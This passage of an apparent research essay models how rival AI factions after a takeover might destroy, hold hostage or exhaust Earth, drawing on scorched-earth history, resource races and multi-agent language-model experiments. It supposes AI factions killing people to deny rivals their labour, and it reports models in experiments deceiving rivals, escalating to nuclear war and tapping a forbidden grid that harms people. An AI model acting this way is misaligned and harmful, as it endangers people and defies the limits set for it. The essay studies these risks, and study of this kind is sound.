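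But Germany needed manganese for steel, so its engineers repaired the manganese mines at Nikopol with machinery from less important iron mines. By September 1942 output had passed its prewar high. Priemel thinks the German war effort would probably have collapsed well before 1945 without Ukraine's raw materials. The Soviet demolitions therefore achieved least at the sites Germany had most to gain from, because the Germans put the most effort into repairing them. The same delay would hurt AI factions more. If industry doubled every year, captured factories that took a year to repair would be worth only about half as much relative to everything else.

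Moving factories served the Soviet Union better than destroying them, because it could keep using them. *Heavy Industry of the Zaporizhzhia Region during the German-Soviet War (1941–1942)* (Chumachenko, 2025) describes an aircraft engine plant that left Zaporizhzhia in August 1941 in about 3,000 railway wagons and was working again by 7 January 1942. The evacuation still disrupted the war effort, and Harrison reports that Soviet aircraft production fell by about half in the last quarter of 1941. An AI could send its software and designs off Earth very quickly, but moving a chip factory into space would be much harder than moving an engine plant by rail.

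Destroying infrastructure to deny it to an enemy has also killed people who were not targets. In August 1941 the Soviet secret police blew up the dam at Zaporizhzhia without warning, sending a wave down the Dnipro. Chumachenko says researchers most often put the deaths at around 100,000. A historian interviewed by RFE/RL calls such figures fabrications and thinks a German report of about 3,000 is closer to the truth. The Germans had the power station running again after about a year, according to the Holodomor Museum's *Crimes of Russian totalitarianism*, and blew up its machinery when they retreated in 1943.

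Chumachenko also blames the removal and destruction of food stocks for mass hunger in the occupied territories that winter, although the Germans were deliberately starving Soviet cities as well. If a retreating AI faction wrecked power stations and transport, billions of people could starve on a planet that was still habitable.

### Germany in 1945

On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industry and supplies in Germany that the enemy might use. The decree made the army responsible for destroying military installations and transport, and regional party leaders responsible for industry (German History in Documents and Images, *Hitler's "Scorched Earth" Decree (Nero Decree)*). Hitler argued that the enemy would destroy everything before retreating, so the further use Germans could expect from whatever they left standing, U, was zero. Two AI factions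 could persuade themselves of the same thing, and each could destroy what it held because it expected the other to do so later.

Albert Speer, the armaments minister, protested. In a letter of 29 March he wrote that Hitler had told him there was no need to consider what the German people would require even for a primitive existence. Speer had his ministry put in charge of the destruction, and with help from the army and civil administration he prevented much of it. He later used these documents in his defence at Nuremberg, so he had reason to make his role look good. Germany also no longer had the means to carry out the order, according to WW2 Days' *Nazi Minister to Quash Hitler’s “Nero Order”*.

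Speer and the officials who helped him expected to go on living in Germany. Most wartime commanders also expect to live among the survivors and need the same food, power and roads. Soviet leaders meant to return to Ukraine. Wartime cases therefore can't show how far denial would go if neither the people who ordered it nor those who carried it out needed anything from the place afterwards. Hitler came closest to needing nothing, but he depended on other people to carry out his orders. An AI faction based in space could use robots or copies of itself, which might have no reason to refuse.

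### Kuwait in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and wired some of its oil wells with explosives within days. According to the US Department of Defense, Iraqi forces tested explosives on six wells in December. They began destroying wells when the US-led Coalition's air strikes started in January 1991, but destroyed most of them in February as a ground attack approached. They set fire to or damaged more than 750 of Kuwait's 943 wells. The timing fits the condition, since Iraq kept most of the wells intact until it was about to lose them.

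Iraq never explained why it set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. The Department of Defense suggests that Iraq wanted to leave nothing valuable behind, hide its troops under smoke, and damage a competitor that favoured low oil prices. The fires failed as a defence, and the Coalition freed Kuwait City four days after its ground attack began. Firefighters capped the last well in November 1991.

The threat of retaliation can't have deterred Iraq much by then, because the Coalition was already bombing it. But the regime survived, and Iraq eventually paid about $52 billion in compensation for the invasion as a whole. A faction that expected to survive its defeat would have to include such compensation in C.

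### Destruction that didn't happen

It is harder to find a clear case in which someone could have destroyed an asset but chose not to. Even in Kuwait, Iraq held back a little. A captured document translated by the US Department of Defense (1995) mentions a presidential order not to blow up the oilfield towers, even though the unit had enough explosives left for another hundred wells.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US officials told DVIDS, the American military's media service, that Saddam Hussein had the means and the intent to blow up his own country's oil fields if he was deposed. Iraqi forces set fire to only a handful of wells. Saddam may have expected to stay in power and need the oil, or he may have run out of time, since American and British troops reached the southern fields within days.

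The United States and Britain also planned to destroy wells, pipelines and refineries across the Middle East if the Soviet Union invaded, according to *US, Britain planned to blow up Middle East oilfields* (2016). The Soviet Union never invaded, so the two governments never had to decide whether to carry out the plans. The case shows only that states can prepare to destroy an asset and still leave it alone for decades while the chance of losing it stays low.

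### Earth before and after industry leaves

At first nearly all industry would be on Earth. A faction would have little reason to wreck its own share, but it might attack its rival's. When Germany planned its invasion of the Soviet Union, it meant to capture the mines and factories of eastern Ukraine and bomb the industry in the Ural Mountains, which was beyond the territory it intended to occupy. A faction could likewise seize the factories it could hold and bomb the rest. This would be more dangerous for people than a faction wrecking factories it already held. Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait needed only 30 to 40 pounds of explosive per oil well, but an attacker that couldn't reach a factory might use nuclear weapons.

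A faction would have the strongest incentive to destroy factories on Earth once its industry in space was self-sufficient but perhaps half its factories were still on the planet. It could then do without Earth, and its rival would gain a lot by capturing what was there.

Much later, a rival would gain almost nothing industrially by capturing Earth. An industry there small enough for people to live with, using about 60 times as much energy as humanity does today, would use roughly three trillionths of the Sun's output.

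Earth's rock and metal would still be worth more than its factories, but making the planet uninhabitable wouldn't keep them from a rival, because machines don't need a living planet. Blowing Earth apart completely would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about a week, and would make the rock easier to collect. To keep a rival from mining Earth, a faction would have to occupy or guard it, which need not harm anyone living there.

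### People as workers, allies and makers of new AIs

While robots were scarce, rival AIs would want control of people for their labour. The Soviet Union sent skilled workers east along with its machines, including 13,000 workers from the Zaporizhzhia region's iron and steel plants. Penter describes coal faces in the Donbas that stood empty because the Germans couldn't find enough miners. An AI faction losing control of Earth couldn't evacuate billions of people, so it might consider killing them to keep its rival from using their labour.

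A faction that was still fighting for Earth would have good reason not to do this, because the survivors would probably help its rival. In early 1942, more than 20,000 people in Stalino, now Donetsk, volunteered to work in Germany, mainly because they were hungry. Few people volunteered once they heard how Germany treated its workers, and by April the occupiers were using the police to round people up. AI factions that needed human workers might do better by competing to treat them well.

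People could also be a threat because they might build another superintelligence. Shulman thinks guarding them would take few resources, but that depends on the stage of the conflict. If each person had three AI guards, each using a kilowatt (about as much as one of today's most powerful AI chips), guarding 8 billion people would take 24 trillion watts, more than humanity uses now. After industry had doubled ten times, the guards would need about 0.1% of all power used. For an AI with the Sun's entire output, they would need less than a tenth of a trillionth. So Shulman is right about an established AI civilisation, even if its guards are no more efficient than today's chips.

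An AI that had only just taken over could guard the chip factories and large data centres instead of the people. There are far fewer of these, and people would struggle to build a superintelligence without them. Guarding them would be harder during a war, because a rival could give people chips or attack the guards. Christiano thinks that killing most humans could be the easiest way for a relatively weak AI to win a conflict, but that a very powerful one would gain only a negligible advantage from it.

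### Earth as a hostage or neutral ground

Even if Earth's resources no longer mattered, a faction could threaten the planet because someone else valued it. If faction A cared about keeping Earth habitable and faction B didn't, B could demand nearly everything the planet was worth to A, as it could when bargaining over withdrawal. Christiano also expects that weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out some of those threats.

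B would have a reason to keep Earth habitable for as long as A kept making concessions, since destroying it would end B's leverage. A might do better to refuse and promise a retaliation that would set B back by more than it hoped to extort. But B might not believe this, and A's refusal could lead to Earth's destruction. A faction that cares about Earth therefore protects it against some dangers but also gives rivals a reason to threaten it.

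The factions could also make Earth neutral ground, with no weapons or major industry there. If neither side could capture the planet quickly, neither would need to destroy it to keep the other from taking it. Such an agreement would be easiest to keep late in the expansion, when the factions had little to gain from Earth's resources.

Withdrawing from Earth early would spare people the waste heat of further growth, but it would also remove one of Earth's protections. As long as both factions had factories there, neither could devastate whole regions without risking its own machines.

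Retaliation deters a faction only if it still has something to lose. A faction facing certain elimination would have almost no use left for Earth and no reason to fear punishment, so even a small wish to hurt its rival could lead it to destroy the planet. The winning side could reduce this danger by offering the losing faction acceptable terms, such as a secure share of the asteroids, which it would lose if it harmed Earth.

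## Historical races for open-access resources and what survived them

People have often raced one another for open-access resources, and those races are the nearest thing to a record of what competitors leave behind.

### Why open access leads to overuse

In 1951 the Canadian economist Scott Gordon surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island. Lobster catches had not risen for years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown a great deal, and the fishermen earned little. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, describe how he turned this observation into a theory. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that what people call overexploitation is mostly a sign that the sea yields no profit beyond the cost of fishing. His model has four equations:

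P = a − bL

L = cEP

C = qE

R = L − C

P is the fish population, L the catch, E the number of boats, C the total cost of fishing and R the profit. Fish sell at 1 per unit. In an invented example, the sea holds a = 900 units of fish if nobody fishes, each unit of catch lowers the population by b = 2, each boat catches a fraction c = 1% of the fish present, and each boat costs q = 1 to run.

| Boats | Catch | Profit | Fish left |
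|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 225 | 175 | 450 |
| 100 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| 200 | 360 | 160 | 180 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 100 |

Total profit is highest with 100 boats. One more boat would catch about 3 units, so its owner would gain 2 after costs. But the total catch would rise by only 1, because the other boats would catch 2 fewer. Nobody can keep the newcomer out, so boats keep arriving until there are 400 and no profit is left.

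Open access leaves only the fish that aren't worth catching. Their number is q/c, which is 100 in the example and falls to 50 if boats cost half as much to run. Better technology therefore leaves fewer fish.

Gordon's equations leave out how fish reproduce, so in them more boats always catch more fish. According to Parent and colleagues, the biologist Milner Schaefer gave the model a proper biological basis three years later. With his growth equation, heavy fishing eventually reduces the catch as well as the profit.

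The ecologist Garrett Hardin made a similar argument famous in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, a passage from his 1968 essay. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets everything it sells for but shares the damage from overgrazing with the others. If there are ten herdsmen, he bears a tenth of the damage he does, so he adds another animal. Everyone else does the same until the pasture is ruined. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that an amateur mathematician named Lloyd had made the same point in the 1830s. Karpoff (2021) thinks Hardin's version is conceptually flawed and prefers the work of earlier economists, including Gordon.

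A herdsman who overgrazes a shared pasture bears some of the damage himself, but an AI faction that didn't care about people would bear none of the harm its waste heat did to them.

### How groups avoid the outcome

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which users had managed a shared resource for generations. *Revisiting the Commons*, by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, compares grassland in three neighbouring countries. In Mongolia, herders kept traditional group ownership and moved between seasonal pastures, and about a tenth of the land was degraded. Russia imposed state collectives, and three-quarters of its pasture was degraded. China tried collectives and then private plots, and more than a third of its pasture was degraded.

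Ostrom, in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, reports that 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had made their own rules about who could fish and how. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems she covers, and 18 of those performed well. For the 12 run by governments, she gives both a success rate of 40% and a count of seven successes, which would be 58%. Her team screened over 500 case studies and kept the few that recorded enough detail, so these figures don't show how often groups succeed in general.

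Ostrom could not find specific rules that worked everywhere, but the lasting systems had broader features in common:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit most contribute most.
- Most users have a say in the rules.
- Users, or people answerable to them, keep watch on one another and on the resource.
- A first offence brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones.
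- There is a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government accepts the users' right to make rules.

Some of this would suit AI factions, since there might be only two or three of them, they could talk to one another easily, and satellites could measure everyone's waste heat. Ostrom also found that none of the groups permanently stopped cooperating to punish a single breach. A faction that exceeded its heat limit might likewise forfeit a few asteroids instead of setting off a race to build on Earth.

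Catch limits protected the North Pacific halibut for decades, but crews still raced to catch the largest share before the fleet reached the season's limit. The race wasted money and endangered the crews. A cap on Earth's total heat would start a similar race unless each faction had its own quota.

Other conditions for cooperation would also be missing. Ostrom and colleagues expect users to cooperate when they depend on a resource for much of their living and care about its future, but AI factions would be planning to move most of their industry elsewhere. They also warn that global resources are harder to manage than local ones, because treaties need everyone's consent and change is fast. There is also only one globe, so nobody can learn from a failure and start again elsewhere. Global management does sometimes work, as when concentrations of ozone-depleting gases levelled off after the 1987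 treaty, but carbon dioxide kept rising.

The more serious difficulty is that herders and irrigators conserve what they themselves need. AI factions that followed all of Ostrom's principles might successfully limit Earth's heat, but at a level that suited their machines and killed people.

### Bison

In the 1500s North America had 25 to 30 million bison. Settlers took more than a century to wipe out those east of the Mississippi, and by about 1865 there were 10 to 15 million left, mostly on the Great Plains. According to *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor 2011), hunters killed almost all of these in little more than ten years.

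Taylor argues that an invention triggered the slaughter of the bison. Until about 1870, a bison hide was worth little unless the animal had died in midwinter with a thick coat. Then tanners in England and Germany found a way to turn the hides into tough leather for boot soles and machine belts. A very good hunter could kill 75 to 100 bison a day. By one contemporary estimate, hunters killed nearly three million in Kansas between 1872 and 1874. Taylor calculates that hunters could have sustainably killed at most 750,000 a year across the whole Great Plains.

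The southern bison herd was gone by 1879. The northern herd lasted longer, largely because the Sioux still controlled its range. Hunters moved in after the US Army defeated the Sioux and the railway reached Montana, and they shipped the last hides east in 1884. Taylor estimates that about six million hides went abroad between 1871 and 1883, which implies that hunters killed nearly nine million bison.

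The price of bison hides hardly moved even though hunters sold so many, because buyers could use them for many of the same things as cattle hides, and the world market for cattle hides was very large. A drop in price might have slowed the hunting. An industry that keeps doubling would be a similar kind of buyer, because it would have a use for any amount of metal.

In Taylor's model the smallest herd worth hunting is

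S = w / (pα)

where w is what a hunter could earn in another job, p is the price of a hide and α measures the skill of the best hunter. This is Gordon's remainder again, with a hunter's wage in place of the running costs of a boat. Fewer than 100 wild bison remained in the Great Plains states by the late 1880s. Taylor notes that a population that small may stop breeding because animals can't find mates or are too closely related, so a remnant isn't safe just because nobody bothers to hunt it.

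The race for bison hides stopped because hardly any bison were left. People had condemned the slaughter in newspapers and letters to congressmen as it happened, with little effect. Because hides sold for modest prices, people also had little reason to regulate hunting or claim ownership of the herds. The species survived because a few ranchers, such as Charles Goodnight in Texas, caught some of the last animals and bred them. Almost all of today's bison descend from five herds started this way.

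In 1886 William Hornaday, a taxidermist at the Smithsonian Institution, persuaded it to pay for an expedition to preserve the bison for posterity by shooting some of the last ones and stuffing them. He later became a leading campaigner for living bison, but his first idea of preservation resembled that of an AI that scans people's brains and then uses their planet.

### Whales

*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) adds up the catches of industrial whalers in the twentieth century. NOAA Fisheries' *First Estimate of Number of Whales Killed During Industrial Whaling 1900-1999* (2015) describes the result as the first global figure. Scientific American reports that whalers killed 2.9 million whales, about 2.05 million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. Rocha thinks this was the largest hunt in history by weight.

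Whalers killed whales faster as their equipment improved. They killed as many sperm whales between 1900 and mid-1962 as in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined, according to Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*. They also killed 379,000 blue whales, and perhaps 10,000 are alive today. Around Antarctica, where blue whales had been most numerous, biologists think fewer than 1% were left at the lowest point.

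Whaling countries set catch limits through an international commission from the late 1940s, but the limits were far too high, and some members cheated. The Soviet Union killed 534,204 whales over the 20th century and did not report 178,811, or one in three. The commission did not agree to stop commercial whaling until 1982, and the ban took effect a few years later. By then most companies had quit whaling because whales were scarce and other oils had replaced whale oil.

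Gordon's remainder, the stock left when hunting stops being profitable, may not survive competitors that aren't seeking profit. Managers of the Soviet whaling fleets had to meet state targets, and they kept hunting after a private company would have stopped.

Ownership might not have saved the whales either. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a sole owner may make the most money by wiping out a slow-breeding species and investing the proceeds, if investments grow faster than the population. Whale populations grow by a few per cent a year. If industry doubled every year, hardly anything alive on Earth would be worth keeping as an investment.

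### Oil in East Texas

Oil moves underground towards whichever well pumps hardest. Under the rule of capture, a Texas landowner owned whatever came up through his own wells, including oil that had been under his neighbour's land. He therefore had to drill quickly or lose the oil under his own land to his neighbours. Parent and colleagues report that Gordon mentioned petroleum as a parallel to fish.

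In October 1930, prospectors found the East Texas oil field, then the largest known in the United States, under thousands of small properties. Less than a year later, more than a thousand wells were producing around 900,000 barrels a day, and the price had fallen from about a dollar a barrel to as little as ten cents. In the town of Kilgore, owners drilled 24 wells on little more than an acre. The pumping lowered the pressure that pushed the oil to the surface, which might have left much of the oil in the ground for good.

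The race ended because the state and federal governments, which were stronger than the drillers, stopped it. In August 1931 the governor sent in the National Guard to shut the wells down. The state then gave each well a quota, but owners smuggled large amounts of oil past the inspectors until 1935, when Congress banned shipping illegal oil across state lines.

Quotas rescued the oil field by keeping prices and reservoir pressure high, and it went on to yield more than five billion barrels. This shows that a regulated race can use up a resource more completely than an unregulated one.

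### Fur seals

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and feed far out at sea. When the United States bought the Pribilof Islands with the rest of Alaska in 1867, the islands had roughly two million seals. Hunters on the islands could pick out young males, which the herd could spare. From the 1880s, Canadian and later Japanese crews shot seals in the open ocean, where anyone was free to hunt. Many of the seals they killed were nursing mothers, whose pups starved, and many others sank before the crews could reach them. By 1911 only about a tenth of the seals were left.

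That year the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to end hunting at sea. Canada and Japan each got 15% of the skins the Americans took on the Pribilofs, and Russia shared its skins the same way. The herd recovered to well over a million within a few decades.

No government stood above these four countries, so their treaty is the best historical match for one among AI factions. It worked for much the same reason that one faction might be able to compensate another for leaving Earth to humanity. Killing seals on land was so much less wasteful than shooting them at sea that the two countries with islands could compensate the other two and still gain. But the four countries protected the seals because they all wanted the skins.

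### Land that nobody wanted

National parks seem closer to the hopeful case for Earth, in which competitors leave something alone because it is worth so little to them. The historian Alfred Runte argued in *National Parks* (1979) that Congress created parks only where it believed the land was worthless for farming, mining, logging and grazing. The senator who introduced the Yosemite bill in 1864 assured his colleagues that the land had no other use. When some of the land turned out to be valuable, Congress took it back. It removed more than 500 square miles from Yosemite in 1905, largely to please miners and loggers, and in 1913 it let San Francisco dam one of the park's valleys for water.

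Another historian, Richard Sellars, objected that politicians who wanted a park had good reason to call the land worthless, whatever they thought, because it reduced opposition. Railway companies also expected to make money from tourists, so the land had commercial value that depended on keeping it intact. Congress later spent large sums on valuable timberland for Redwood National Park. These objections weaken Runte's claim about what people believed, but most early parks did lie on high, rugged ground that farmers didn't want.

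The pattern extends well beyond the United States. *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) compared protected and unprotected land in 147 countries and found that in most of them, the protected areas were higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than the country as a whole. At sea, *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea* (Devillers and colleagues, 2015) found that Australia's new national marine reserves made almost no difference to fishing or oil and gas, because planners had put them where there was little of either. The Great Barrier Reef was an exception because its planners had to protect a minimum share of every type of habitat, including some that people wanted to use.

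Governments also weaken or remove protection when land gains value. Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, counted 3,749 cases between 1892 and 2018 of governments shrinking a protected area, abolishing it or weakening its rules. About 62% involved mining, oil, large farms or other industrial projects. Governments removed protection entirely from some 520,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. That is only 2% or 3% of the land they protect today, so reserves usually last, but most have never prevented a very profitable use of the land.

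### Antarctica

Antarctica is the largest piece of land that rivals have agreed to leave alone. By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of it, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty that set the claims aside, banned military activity and let each country inspect the others' bases. The treaty has held for more than sixty years, including through the rest of the Cold War.

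The Antarctic Treaty shows that hostile powers can keep a neutral zone when inspection is easy and nobody expects to gain much from breaking the agreement. It hasn't shown what would happen if somebody expected to gain a lot. Most of the continent lies under ice up to several kilometres thick, and no one has found ore there worth mining. In 1988 the treaty members agreed on rules that would have allowed mining. Australia and France then refused to join, and in 1991 the members banned mining instead. Starting in 2048, countries can ask for a review of the ban.

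Whalers and sealers, meanwhile, emptied the surrounding ocean. The whales were worth taking and the ice wasn't.

### Lands left to Indigenous peoples

Governments have also left land to weaker peoples and promised that it would stay theirs. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, for the Sioux. An army expedition reported gold there in 1874, prospectors rushed in, and Congress took the land in 1877. The government had earlier moved the Cherokee and other nations from the south-east to what is now Oklahoma because settlers wanted their farmland. It opened parts of Oklahoma to settlers in 1889, once good land elsewhere had become scarce. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

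Law did protect some people. The Osage had bought their reservation in Oklahoma, on poor and rocky ground, and they kept the rights to the oil that drillers found there. In the 1920s they were among the richest people in the world per person. But outsiders murdered dozens of them for shares of the oil money. In 1980 the Supreme Court ordered the government to pay the Sioux more than $100 million for the Black Hills. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land.

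Indigenous peoples still own, manage or have rights over roughly a quarter of the world's land, much of it forest, tundra or desert. This is the most hopeful figure in the historical record, because it describes people living in their own homelands rather than animals in a reserve. They have kept this land partly because much of it is remote. But since the 1970s they have also won back a good deal through courts and elections, which humanity could not use after an AI takeover.

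Agreements among strong powers did little for people who weren't party to them. European powers settled many of their disputes over Africa by negotiation in the 1880s and 1890s, and keeping peace with one another made it easier for them to divide the continent.

### Whether Earth would be a remainder

Judging by this record, competitors leave a resource alone while taking it costs more than it is worth, and come back when its price rises or the cost of taking it falls. The main exceptions are places such as the Great Barrier Reef and Redwood National Park, which people paid to keep because they valued them for their own sake.

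When people raced to exploit open-access resources, what survived was usually high, cold or far away. Earth fits this pattern badly in the early years of an industrial expansion, because the remote and difficult places for AI factions that have just taken power are in space. If these factions behaved like hunters and settlers, they would start with Earth and leave Neptune alone for a long time.

The comparison with worthless land works better once a faction gets almost all its energy from collectors in space. Even then, Earth would be more attractive than Antarctica has been, because its rock would be so easy to reach. A superintelligence would also keep making difficult resources easier to extract, which reduces what is left in both Gordon's model and Taylor's.

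Factions whose industry doubled every year would also have only about ten years to save Earth. Texas and Congress brought the oil race under control in less than five years, but they had troops, courts and authority over every driller. The four sealing countries took 25 years to control theirs, counting from the first American seizures of Canadian ships in 1886. Whaling countries took more than thirty years from the founding of their commission. The bison were nearly gone before anyone acted effectively. Superintelligences could negotiate much faster than diplomats, but their industry might also double faster than once a year.

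Bison recovered from small captive herds, and a country can protect one valley while logging the next. Competing superintelligences couldn't keep a tenth of Earth as a reserve in the same way, because waste heat from the rest would warm the whole planet.

Some past races destroyed species that the competitors weren't competing for. Steller's sea cow, a giant relative of the manatee, lived around two islands off Kamchatka, where Europeans first came across it in 1741. Fur hunters on their way to hunt sea otters stopped there to kill it for meat, and by about 1768 it was extinct. The otters survived in small numbers and recovered after the treaty of 1911 gave them some protection too.

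## How current AI systems behave in commons and rivalry experiments

Since 2024, researchers have been running small versions of the races among whalers, bison hunters and oil drillers using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A program describes a situation to several agents, usually copies of the same model. Each agent replies with a move, and the program calculates the result and describes the next round.

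### Sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit, but if fewer than 5 tonnes are left, they never recover. Together the agents can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Two other versions, one with a pasture and one with a river, use the same arithmetic.

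Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models five times in each version. Most models used up the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, but its resource lasted the full 12 months in only 53% of runs. In the four most successful models, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more than agents that could. Adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit cut GPT-4o's success rate to 33%.

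Most of these failures seem to have come from poor foresight rather than greed. The resource lasted four months longer on average when agents were reminded what would happen if everyone took too much. Even a selfish agent gains more if the resource survives, so more capable models should be better at preserving it.

Newer models do manage this among equals. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents share a renewable pool of money for 12 rounds, and ran eleven models five times in each condition. Borah then gave one agent more power. A boss moves last, after seeing what the others took. A king can also take everything that is left. In the final version, the king announces the size of the pool before the others move, and may lie about it. The agents can't otherwise talk. For six of the models, the pool survived in these percentages of runs:

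| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model's restraint among equals therefore poorly predicts what it does when nobody can limit its share. After a takeover, humanity would be worse off than the king's subjects, who get to take something first.

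In runs where the pool survived under a king, GPT-4o and o3 took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, when the pool no longer had to last. A faction about to move its industry into space would similarly have little reason to preserve Earth's resources.

### Laws and scarcity

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested whether agents could govern themselves. Eight models played a 12-round fishery game, with five runs per model in each condition. The agents could always talk to each other, and in some conditions they could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The simulation enforced every law that passed. AI factions outside a simulation could not count on such reliable enforcement.

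When the lake could feed all five agents, laws raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, though this difference could be due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four, that share fell to 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Starting the group with a common stock of 100 units raised the share to 27.5%, and all five agents stayed in the group in ten of the eleven successful runs. These results are mildly encouraging for a period when AIs have plenty of resources, but less so for the first years on Earth.

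Agents in the shrinking fishery often proposed laws to expel a member and then voted them down. Rehm put one such law to repeated votes, varying how the ballot presented it. The law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named an agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot named no one. A treaty between AI factions that set too high a limit on industrial heat would also harm people without naming them.

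Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested how scarce a shared resource must be before AI agents deplete it. In each of 180 runs, four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 drew electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going. All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed. When they needed 20% more than its fastest refill rate, all three ran it down, although using roughly 5% less electricity at night would have prevented this.

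The researchers calculated that selfish agents would still have preserved the reserve if they valued each round 5% less than the one before, but at 10% less they would have depleted it much as the models did. The models therefore failed to accept a small loss even to protect a reserve they needed themselves. The models couldn't communicate, so the experiment didn't test whether talking would have helped.

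### Reasoning and free-riding

Better reasoning doesn't always produce more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents 20 tokens each in each of 15 rounds. Agents could keep their tokens or put them in a common pot, which grew by 60% before the group shared it equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it put in, so the agents faced a prisoner's dilemma.

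Agents could choose a group whose members rewarded and punished one another, but they couldn't talk. Most models were probably run five times, judging by the published percentages. Ordinary models gave an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens a round, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave 5.4 to 12.6. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design gave 18.3. o3-mini gave more on average when the researchers set it to reason for longer, so reasoning didn't lower contributions in every comparison.

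These results are compatible with the fishery results. Restraint in the fishery benefits the agent that shows it, so an agent that reasons well has a selfish reason to hold back. In the token game, an agent that reasons well can see that giving doesn't benefit it. Sparing Earth is more like giving away a token, because a faction that doesn't care about people gets nothing back. More capable AIs might therefore be better at protecting resources they need but no better at protecting those that only people need.

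Reasoning also helped in Rehm's shrinking fishery, raising the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. In all eleven successful runs, the agents avoided starvation by reducing their own population.

### Crises between rival states

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. It then publicly announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

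The models sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts sped up when both sides had a record of doing what they announced. No model chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Since every game included public announcements, the experiment can't show whether rivals would have done better or worse without them.

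Deadlines changed the results greatly. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three quarters with one. One model that was passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at the deadline. AI factions on Earth would also face something like a deadline because of waste heat.

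These games are weak evidence about whether rivals could reach a settlement like those Fearon describes. Every game ended with a winner, so they were more a test of which side would give way than of whether the two sides could divide what they were fighting over. Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

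Two other studies suggest that competition can worsen behaviour. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that, in simplified AI development races, frontier models followed extreme policies and varied less than people did. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that models behaved more harmfully towards one another in debates with only one winner, though less so when judges focused on the task.

### When people bear the cost

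In most of these experiments, the agents that use up a resource suffer the consequences themselves. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) comes closer to humanity's position after a takeover, because its agents can harm people who have no moves in the game. Four agents try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give one another power, or tap an electricity grid that supplies ten units at once. The instructions state that the grid powers hospitals and homes, that tapping it harms people, and that doing so is forbidden.

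Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in 570 runs, using some of the runs to try ways of improving the agents' behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, even when power was scarce. At least four other models tapped it heavily. Qwen 2.5 72B did so about 31 times per run when power was scarce, out of at most 52 opportunities. It still did so about 20 times when all four agents started with enough power to survive without taking more. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the 11 models.

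The agents could talk, but they hardly ever gave one another power. Sharing the battery equally would have kept all four alive even in the scarce condition. Every run allowed talking, so the effect of communication is again unknown.

The differences between models matter if rival factions come from different companies, because one careless faction could be enough to make Earth uninhabitable. If three factions ran on three of these 11 models chosen at random, there would be nearly an 80% chance that at least one was among the four heavy users.

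Some things about this design make it a poor match for rivalry over Earth. An agent that leaves the grid alone doesn't fall behind a competitor, and the damage to people never reaches a point of no return. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines a powerless third party with a race. It would need at least these features:

- Agents score by their final share of all industry, so that a loss to one is a gain to its rivals.
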